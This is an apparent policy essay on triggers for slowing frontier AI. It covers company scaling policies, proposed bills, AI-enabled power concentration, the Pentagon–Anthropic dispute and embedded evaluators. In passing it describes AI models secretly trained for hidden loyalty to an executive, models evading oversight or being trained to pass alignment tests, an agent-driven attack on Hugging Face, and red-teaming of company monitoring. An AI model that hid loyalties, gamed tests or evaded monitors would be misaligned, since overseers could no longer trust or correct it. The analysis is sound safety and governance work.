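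MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiations and no discussion of export controls. Such an exchange would be easier to sustain than arms-control talks and could start immediately, but it could not produce a compute cap, which must be negotiated and depends on tracking chips. It might include joint tests of inspection equipment, since these would not commit either country to slowing down. If both countries later wanted to slow down, the tests would let them do so sooner.

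Checking compliance with the military understanding would be much harder than inspecting a data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report that finds workable ways to verify many AI agreements, warns of severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Inspectors would have to examine drone and missile software that each country keeps secret from the other, and an update could change that software the day after they left.

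## Which risks the lists share and which they leave out

The table compares the main cases so far. Some of these rules are in force and some are only proposals. The third row describes a slowdown that OpenAI had not planned.

| Case | Signal | Threshold | Who measures | Who decides | Response | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, if it has a clear lead | Pace of AI research | Double the normal rate, or AI that can replace its researchers | Anthropic | Chief executive and scaling officer | Delay | A strong safety argument, or loss of the lead |
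| OpenAI's framework (Astra) | Cyber capability | "Critical" | OpenAI, with outside testers | OpenAI's leadership | Halt to work that falls short of new controls | Safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack | Agents' behaviour | None set in advance | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI | Two-week pause in some training | Better isolation, monitoring and training |
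| Amodei's waiting period (proposal) | A new model's capability | "Significantly greater" | Not settled | A government agency | 60 to 90 days without using the model for AI research | Time, unless the agency extends it |
| AI Futures' risk ceiling (proposal) | Estimated existential risk | For example, 1% a month | Assessors inside the company | US government | Safer methods or slower work | Risk back under the ceiling |
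| California's SB 53 | Training compute | 10^26 operations | The developer | Nobody can order a halt | Publication and reporting | None needed |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | None for withdrawal | The developer and the Commission | European Commission | Restriction or withdrawal | No set test |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | No number | Licensed verifiers, for the biggest developers | Secretary of Commerce | Suspension | Criteria written into the order, or expiry |
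| US export controls, June 2026 | Possible foreign military use | Unpublished | Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce | Licence for foreign users | A new evaluation, on unpublished criteria |
| Sanders and Casar's pause (bill) | Training compute | 10^25 operations | Not settled | Congress | Pause in advanced AI | A new department with staff and rules |
| MIRI's treaty (draft) | Training compute | 10^24 operations | International inspectors | The treaty's members | Ban on larger runs | Agreement of both the US and China |

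Most of the signals measure how much computing power a developer uses or what its models can do. The Commerce Department also worried about who might use a model abroad. None of these rules makes control of AI by a few people in the developer's own country a reason to slow it down.

### Google's framework and eleven others

Google DeepMind's scaling policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, sets "Critical Capability Levels" for four subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research. A model reaches the higher of the two research levels if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. The cyber level is vaguer. A model reaches it if it can help with major attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", and Google gives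 no number for "severe".

In April 2026 Google added lower levels for weapons and misalignment. A model reaches the new misalignment level when it can understand its situation and avoid basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

Google's tests are supposed to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. Staff then assess the risk and choose safeguards, and "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google does not say who that is. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reasonably calls the governance section thin, since it is a single paragraph.

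Little in the framework would force Google to stop training. A model at the cyber or weapons level needs safeguards against misuse before outside release, but not before internal use or further development. Further development does depend on adequate security, but Google makes that judgment itself. It can, for example, judge its security adequate because it matches that of other developers of similar models, so weak security at those developers makes the condition easier to meet. For the higher research level, Google recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4, but says the whole field must adopt it.

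METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. Only six have both. The risks that METR lists for each company produce these counts:

| Risk | Policies that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks, including malware | 11 |
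| Automated AI research or loss of control | 8 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |
| Concentrated power | 0 |

The comparison dates from December 2025, so the count of eight includes Anthropic's old promise to pause. The risks listed have changed less than the promises. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, including automated research.

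### Why the same dangers recur

Triggers work well for biological weapons and cyberattacks because how a malicious person would use the model is easy to describe, testers can measure at least part of the ability, and the harm could reach thousands of people within days or weeks. They work less well for loss of control because test results depend so much on the set-up. But the July attack on Hugging Face showed how loss of control could begin, and a developer can track the share of its own research that AI is doing.

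Google recommends only moderate security for a highly manipulative model, partly because of the "lower velocity of harm" and partly because society can defend itself. How fast a harm develops is a sensible basis for choosing what deserves an emergency stop, because a legislature has time to pass an ordinary law against a harm that takes ten years to build up.

That reasoning fails if the harm weakens the legislature in the meantime. The agreement among companies also means less than it seems to, because they didn't write their lists independently. METR proposed this kind of policy in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Companies that wrote their lists later could start from the risks in earlier ones.

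### How a few people could use AI to take power

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines the extreme case as one in which AI gives a small group enough power to severely disempower most people, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A useful trigger would have to take effect long before that point, because afterwards nobody outside the group could enforce it.

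The most detailed account of how this could happen is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and enough refusals can bring a dictator down. AI that outperforms top human experts could replace all of them. Forethought describes three dangers:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** An army replaces soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first.
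- **Hidden loyalty.** A chief executive orders the company's AI workforce to make the next model secretly loyal to that executive. The model passes the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to military systems that pass every security test.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials have far better AI than anyone else for hacking, political strategy or weapons design.

A group with one of these advantages could order military robots to seize the government, hack someone else's robots, or secretly build its own force of drones. It would not need to control the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep the other forces from intervening. A head of state could also take a slower route by using AI to win elections, watch opponents and find legal loopholes, then declare an emergency.

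These dangers all require AI far more capable than what existed when Forethought wrote, and the first two also require governments or armies to use it widely. Hidden loyalty is the most speculative. Researchers have trained models to conceal a goal, but Forethought considered those examples basic and easy to detect. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) thinks defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do.

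Exclusive access is a nearer risk, because developers already use their models internally for months before releasing them. Safety triggers can make it worse. For example, restricting Astra's strongest cyber abilities to vetted defenders kept them from criminals, but it also left a small group with better tools than everyone else. Forethought wants dangerous abilities shared with several parties that can check on each other, such as auditors, government safety institutes and more than one branch of government. It does not conclude that companies should release everything.

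### What someone could observe

Forethought lists many things that companies should disclose or control, but it sets no thresholds for a slowdown. The thresholds and responses below illustrate how a government could turn some of the items on its list into triggers.

| Signal | Possible threshold | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between a company's best internal model and the best public one | More than six months in hacking, strategy or AI research | No stronger model until independent bodies have access to this one |
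| Use of models without safeguards | Any executive or official whose use nobody logs | Suspend that person's access |
| Changes to a model's weights, data or training code | A change that nobody can explain, or an auditor refused access | Stop using the model to build others |
| Control of autonomous weapons | One person who can command enough of them for a coup | No further deployment until several people share control |

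The second signal looks the most practical. Companies can already record who uses a model, for what, and with how much compute, and a request to be exempt from this logging would be easy to recognize. But the people in charge could turn the logging off, so missing logs would have to count as crossing the threshold, and someone outside the company would have to receive copies.

Market shares are easier to measure but make a poor trigger. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of AI computing capacity. Nvidia would already have crossed a threshold set at half the chip market, but that would not show that anyone was misusing that position.

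The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* suggests a way to use weak signals like these. As intelligence agencies do, it separates signs that might indicate a threat from documented evidence of one. A growing market share could prompt closer inspection, while an executive's unlogged use of an unguarded model could justify a stop. Nobody knows how well this would work, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that very few people have tried anything to prevent the problem.

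Only in a few places do the existing lists come close to covering the risk that the people who run or own an AI company will use its AI to gain power. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard highly automated research against misuse by its own staff, including chief executives, but doesn't commit to achieving this alone. Google monitors the risk of misuse by insiders but considers background checks and access restrictions enough for now. The Beijing red lines cover an AI increasing its own power but don't mention an owner using AI to gain power.

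The difficulty of measuring power concentration can't fully explain why the lists leave it out, since loss of control is hard to measure too. Forethought thinks the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A trigger for power concentration would restrict many of the people who write and enforce the other triggers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

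A dispute over military contracts gives some idea of who would act. Anthropic let the US military use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

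President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with the company (Fortune, 2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

A government's demand to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons could be treated as a signal of concentrating power. In February, only the company that refused such a demand acted on that signal, and it lost a customer. Its refusal did not slow AI development and could not have stopped the Pentagon from buying another company's model. More than 100 Google workers asked their own company for similar limits, according to Fortune. The executive branch was unlikely to act because it had made the demand.

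Months later, the courts ruled on whether the government could lawfully exclude Anthropic, not on whether AI should be used for surveillance. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a California judge found a parallel designation to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under another law by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to grant the request.

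The dispute shows a weakness in contracts between companies and governments, which Forethought called particularly promising because they are fairly easy to arrange and would address much of the risk. Forethought also pointed out that a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon could not change Anthropic's terms, but it could drop the company and label it a risk. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court's majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to use Claude was a national-security risk. If the ruling stands, other suppliers may hesitate to insist on limits of their own.

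Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot", which seems fair for surveillance but less so for weapons. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons largely because today's models are too unreliable to control them, and better models could remove that objection. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and its demand is not evidence that anyone planned a coup.

The Pentagon also has a serious case. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic, and a military has good reason not to depend on a supplier's permission for lawful operations. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei partly accepted this when he argued that Congress should set the limits. Unlike a contract, a law could bind the Pentagon and every supplier at once.

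### The power to stop AI is also power

An official who can halt any frontier model can halt a favoured company's rivals, or keep the public from using a model that the government continues to use. Anthropic's Pentagon case illustrates this worry. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), also thinks the decision creates more uncertainty for contractors. Yet Anthropic's chief executive wants a government agency to have the power to block training runs.

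Forethought shares part of the worry. It warns that a leading company could lobby for restrictions on its competitors, and it advises governments not to merge frontier development into a single project unless that is needed to reduce other risks. A single project might be safer from foreign spies, but no independent developer would have comparable AI to check the project's AI for hidden loyalties.

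Letting AI development continue at full speed can also concentrate power. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rivals. If AI research then speeds up tenfold for everyone, its three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Slowing every company would make that lead less dangerous, but stopping only its rivals would make it more dangerous.

The objection is therefore strongest against secret or open-ended powers, such as the one the Commerce Department used in June. It is weaker against an order that expires, follows published criteria and also stops the government from using the model. The FRONTIER Act's orders would expire and have written release criteria. The bill's sponsors could reduce the danger further by requiring a second body, outside the President's control, to approve any renewal.

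### Other risks without a trigger

People could also lose influence without anyone seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. That reason weakens as AI replaces both. Forethought compares this to oil-rich states, whose rulers depend less on taxpayers and often answer to them less. The risk is missing from the lists mainly because it is hard to measure. No single model causes it and, as with lost jobs, halting training would leave existing models in use. Rules that reserve certain decisions for humans would address it more directly.

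The lists only partly cover damage to public knowledge. Google's manipulation level, which Google calls exploratory, covers a model that can substantially change people's beliefs in conversation. It does not cover the broader problem that Stead and Hobbs describe, in which whoever controls the AI systems that people rely on for information can shape what a whole population believes. Testing one model cannot reveal this problem, and competition between providers and openness about how they select information would probably help more than a pause.

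None of the triggers in the opening table covers the welfare of AI systems. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or otherwise matter morally, and that companies should start assessing them. A welfare trigger would be hard to set mainly because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness and a model's own statements may only reflect its training. The subject is also unwelcome to companies, because one that found evidence of suffering in its product might have to stop running it.

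Many small harms can add up to a large one without any of them reaching a threshold. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls such risks "accumulative" and argues that they could eventually leave society too fragile to survive a shock. California's law misses them because it requires a single incident, and Google's new lower level for weapons still concerns attacks that do significant harm. Fraud laws, liability and insurance are usually better remedies because they can deal with each harm as it happens, but they work poorly when victims cannot tell that AI was involved or lose too little to sue. A regulator could add up reported losses each year and open an inquiry when the total passed a set amount, even if no single case justified stopping a model.

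## Who writes the list, who measures and who decides

The lists contain little about how their own authors might misuse AI, so it matters who writes them. A slowdown involves three powers: choosing the triggers, judging whether a model or an event has met one, and ordering the response. OpenAI held all three when it slowed work on Astra, and so did the Commerce Department when it restricted Anthropic's models. The FRONTIER Act would divide them. Congress would choose the trigger, licensed verifiers would often be the first to judge a model, and the Secretary of Commerce would order the response.

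### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to set thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable unless reduced. Each company would choose its own thresholds, with advice from outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies had until a second summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their policies.

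Two days before the Paris summit, METR's *Updates* listed eight companies with published policies, half of the original sixteen. By December 2025, METR had twelve policies to compare, including two from companies that signed up after Seoul.

The Seoul promise covered both development and deployment, but only six of the twelve published policies included conditions for halting both. Most of the policies describe worrying capabilities but don't say what probability of disaster would be intolerable. In February 2026, Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional on what its rivals do. Nobody outside the companies could penalise them for these omissions or changes.

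Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said in Seoul that they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but the Paris summit ended without any such thresholds.

### Six candidates

| Candidate | What it knows | Conflicts of interest | How others can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The most about their own models and training | Revenue, and fear of falling behind | Whistleblowers, public criticism, fines for breaking published promises |
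| Outside evaluators | A lot, if developers give them access | Fees, free computing, friends and future jobs at the companies | Other scientists can check the evidence they publish |
| Government agencies | Secret intelligence, and reports from every developer | Pressure from politicians and from industry | Courts and legislators |
| Legislatures | Little about models, more about what people will accept | Donors and the next election | Voters, courts, later laws |
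| Courts | What the parties bring to one case, usually after the harm | Few direct ones | Appeals and new laws |
| The public | Which risks and costs people are willing to bear | Today's voters may ignore people abroad and later generations | Public debate and the next election |

None of the six would be good at all three jobs. How much risk to accept is a question of values, and an engineer at Anthropic has no more authority on it than anyone else. A legislature is better suited to answer it, but would be very bad at judging whether a model can break into a hardened browser. Agencies and evaluators can judge that if developers cooperate.

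OpenAI has proposed a governance framework that would strengthen CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, and make it the government's main evaluator of frontier models. CAISI would also measure recursive self-improvement. In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), one analyst objects that the framework lists obligations without saying that they must be met in order or what must be in place first. For example, CAISI would need reliable tests and enough staff before a law could depend on its findings.

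Amodei wants developers to remain liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz quotes this proposal and supports it. Damages cannot undo a catastrophe, but the prospect of a lawsuit gives a company some reason to look for dangers that nobody put on a list.

### What surveys have asked

Surveys find considerable support for slowing down, but offer little guidance on when to do it. The 93% of experts who thought labs should pause over "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" came from a small, selected group of 92 invitees, 51 of whom replied. AI researchers more generally are divided. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, about 35% said a slower pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current pace and 38% a faster one.

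The American public is more cautious, though support for a pause varies with the wording of the question. In April 2023 YouGov asked more than 20,000 adults about the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter, and 69% supported it. The same month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults a differently worded question and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

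Gallup asked 3,128 adults about a clearer trade-off in the spring of 2025. 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. In the same survey, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI themselves.

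None of these surveys asked people to choose between triggers or to say how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept. A better survey would include the downside of each choice. It could ask, for instance, whether people would delay ten harmless models by three months each to stop one that could help terrorists make a weapon.

### Karpf's case against Amodei

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei should not set the industry's pace. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, partly because it would make competitors adopt practices Anthropic already has, and that Anthropic could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way. Karpf would rather see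 the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

Part of this criticism is unfair. Karpf writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, but Amodei's essay calls on governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company. By November, as Parekh notes, Amodei wanted an agency that could stop training runs, including Anthropic's. The Federal Trade Commission mostly punishes unfair or deceptive conduct after the fact, so it would need a new law to stop training runs.

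Karpf's argument about revision is stronger, because Anthropic has already rewritten its most important promise. Karpf and Anthropic now agree that a public body should enforce the rules, and disagree mainly about how much influence Anthropic should have over the content of those rules.

### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the companies it oversees. Critics of AI regulation also use it when a large company asks for rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. If an outside evaluation cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales, but 0.02% at one with $50 billion.

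*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. The September essay was received more warmly. Karpf notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Their support does not refute the charge, because rules that keep out newcomers could benefit all the leading companies.

A better reply is that the plan would restrict Anthropic early, because a capability threshold stops whichever company reaches it first and Anthropic's models are among the strongest. Amodei would also let states go further than Congress in most areas of AI safety, and he would not let compliance protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably want the opposite on both.

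The danger is greater with tests and definitions, because an agency short of expertise might copy Anthropic's, which would suit Anthropic's way of building models better than anyone else's. The agency could reduce that risk by inviting smaller developers and outside critics to propose thresholds too, and by publishing its reasons for choosing between them.

### The state lawmakers' letter

Five legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the industry to act before governments could. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, published on 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier labs to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the labs would negotiate together and third parties could verify. They wrote that the labs should cooperate until progress on alignment and safety has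 demonstrably overtaken the race for capabilities, but there is no common scale for comparing progress on safety with progress on capabilities.

It is odd for people who write laws to ask companies to write the rules, especially since none of their own three laws lets a state stop a model on safety grounds. They answer that the framework would not replace government action, and that AI will probably advance faster than governments can act. New York's RAISE Act supports the second point, since it will take effect more than eighteen months after the legislature first passed it.

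Amodei's September essay came out nine days after the letter and covered similar ground. It proposed using outside evaluators for verification and called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. But Amodei warned that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products could easily count as one. Companies risk large fines, executives risk prison, and customers can sue for triple damages. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead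 to dangerous buildings, but the Court would not accept a defence that competition itself was harmful.

European law is similar. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case shows why such laws exist, since companies allowed to meet to delay a dangerous technology could also agree to delay a useful one.

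Some cooperation is fairly safe. Companies can lobby together for a law, publish their safety research, and each decide independently to slow down. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very difficult both socially and legally, so researchers learn about each other's safety work mainly from public reports.

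The president's signature on the White House accord does not exempt its signatories from antitrust law, and neither does a letter from state legislators. A state can protect companies from federal antitrust law only if it makes the limit on competition a clear state policy and actively supervises it. Congress could solve this antitrust problem by requiring the slowdown, because companies would then be following a law instead of an agreement among themselves. It could also pass a narrow exemption that lets companies agree on safety thresholds with officials present, but not on prices, wages or customers.

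### Embedded evaluators

An agreement or a law still needs someone to check what the companies do. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators embedded in a company would do this, with access close to an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why a test just before release is not enough. The Hugging Face attack in July happened much earlier in development, and much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the attack supports its point that a test just before release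 can come too late.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work under these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It also reports that METR may publish its findings without Anthropic being able to veto them. But Anthropic can make METR remove sensitive information in certain predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

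METR kept the important right to tell readers when Anthropic has removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. This is how the public knows how much is missing from METR's November assessment. Redactions have not always been so heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no company had removed anything important to its conclusions.

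Even a heavily redacted assessment can be useful. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic discussed the speed-up in research in its August report and wrote only in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to both versions, suggested that calling the figure roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. Without an outside reader of the private version, the public would not have known about Anthropic's doubt.

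### The comparison with banks

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. American regulators do keep examiners at the largest banks, but on very different terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Resident examiners at large US banks |
|---|---|---|
| Why they are there | Anthropic invited them | The law requires supervision |
| Who pays | METR's donors | Largely the banks, through compulsory fees |
| What they publish | Their findings, after redactions | Very little, because examination reports are confidential |
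| What they can make the company do | Nothing | Their agencies can fine a bank, restrict its business or remove its executives |
| Whether the company can send them away | Yes | No |

Karpf concentrates on the first row, arguing that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and that monitoring does not work without that force. SE Gyges (2026) adds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Both are right about authority. METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop a training run, so its presence alone does not create a trigger.

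Legal authority is not enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. A law on embedded evaluators could therefore specify what must happen after a warning. For example, if an evaluator reported that monitoring did not cover a training run and the company failed to fix this within 14 days, the company would have to stop the run.

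### Is METR independent enough?

Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that might soon apply for a job there, and if they earn a similar salary, the money might come from the same investors who fund Anthropic. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

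METR's funding makes it partly independent of AI companies. It relies on donations and has raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it says it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of their models. Personal ties are harder to remove. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

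METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on automated research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR staff have also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and another three attacking OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new weaknesses at both companies. Captured auditors don't usually behave this way, but this doesn't show what METR would do if Anthropic threatened to withdraw METR's access.

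The complaint about staffing is harder to answer. Putting a team of six at each of five companies would take 30 people, and METR's website lists 25 technical staff.

Accenture, a consulting firm and Anthropic's other large evaluation partner, has more money and more conflicts of interest. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, although it says pooled or government money would be better, and Accenture is the largest customer for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

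How much Accenture's evaluators themselves depend on Anthropic's business matters more than how much the firm does. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, since its yearly revenue is close to $70 billion and $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of that. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's revenue, and Andersen's audit still failed. The people who handled the Enron account had much more to lose than the firm did.

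### Choosing the evaluator and training to the test

A company that can choose its evaluator can look for a lenient one. Suppose five evaluators each independently have a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If the company asks all five and publishes only the most favorable result, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If somebody else picks a single evaluator, the chance of a wrong approval is 20%.

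An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Esther Duflo and three other economists, who published the results in 2013, studied 473 industrial plants that had to have pollution audits. Normally each plant hired and paid its own auditor. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their emissions.

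Anthropic has proposed something similar for AI. Its June framework for legislation would require every frontier developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and would set up a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't shop around for one, as The Decoder reports. No law includes such a system yet, and Anthropic still picks its own evaluators. It plans to publish a proposal on 15 December for how governments could support evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

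An independent evaluator can still get a misleading result if the developer has trained the model to pass. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on alignment tests. Evaluators can check for this by keeping some tests secret and comparing the results. If a model behaves well in 95% of published scenarios but only 70% of equivalent secret ones, the developer has probably trained it to pass the published tests. Embedded evaluators can also search the training data for material that resembles their tests. But because they work in the company's offices and on its computers, they have to keep the secret tests from the company.

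Evaluators disagree about what to do with this access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that they try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Cotra thinks this is premature, because most companies' claims are too vague to disprove. She would prefer that evaluators investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of the evidence as possible so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. Apollo's approach is more useful for a trigger once a company has made a precise claim, such as that its monitoring covers all internal use. Before that, someone has to gather the evidence needed to make such a claim.

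### Revising a trigger without weakening it

Triggers need revision because models become too capable for existing tests and definitions turn out to be vague. But Anthropic removed one threshold two weeks after saying it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached it, and outsiders could not tell whether the company was fixing a flawed rule or trying to avoid the requirements of a sound one.

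The US Constitution deals with a similar conflict of interest. Members of Congress set their own pay, but under the Twenty-seventh Amendment a change cannot take effect until after the next election. A company policy or an agency's rules could apply the same idea to developers:

- A stricter threshold applies immediately, but a looser one applies only to models whose training starts at least six months later.
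- Someone with no financial interest in the result approves any loosening and publishes the reasons.
- The developer publishes how its newest models rate under both the old and the new rule.
- Reviews take place on fixed dates, so that nobody can choose a convenient moment.

Under the first of these rules, Anthropic's February change would not have applied to any model whose training began before late August 2026. Anthropic would still have had to explain how it had reduced the risks from each of those models that crossed the old threshold.

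The delay means that a badly written threshold might hold back harmless models for months. In the meantime, an outside body could exempt a particular model, with written reasons and an expiry date. A company could also weaken a trigger by keeping the threshold but replacing a hard test with an easy one. Evaluators could catch this by running the new test on older models and asking for an explanation if it cleared any that the old test had flagged.

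None of this would bind a legislature, which can always change its own laws. New York lawmakers removed their state's ban on releasing dangerous models before it took effect. Companies can bind themselves more tightly by giving someone else a veto. At Anthropic, the obvious choice is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company. For now, the board only has to consult the Trust.
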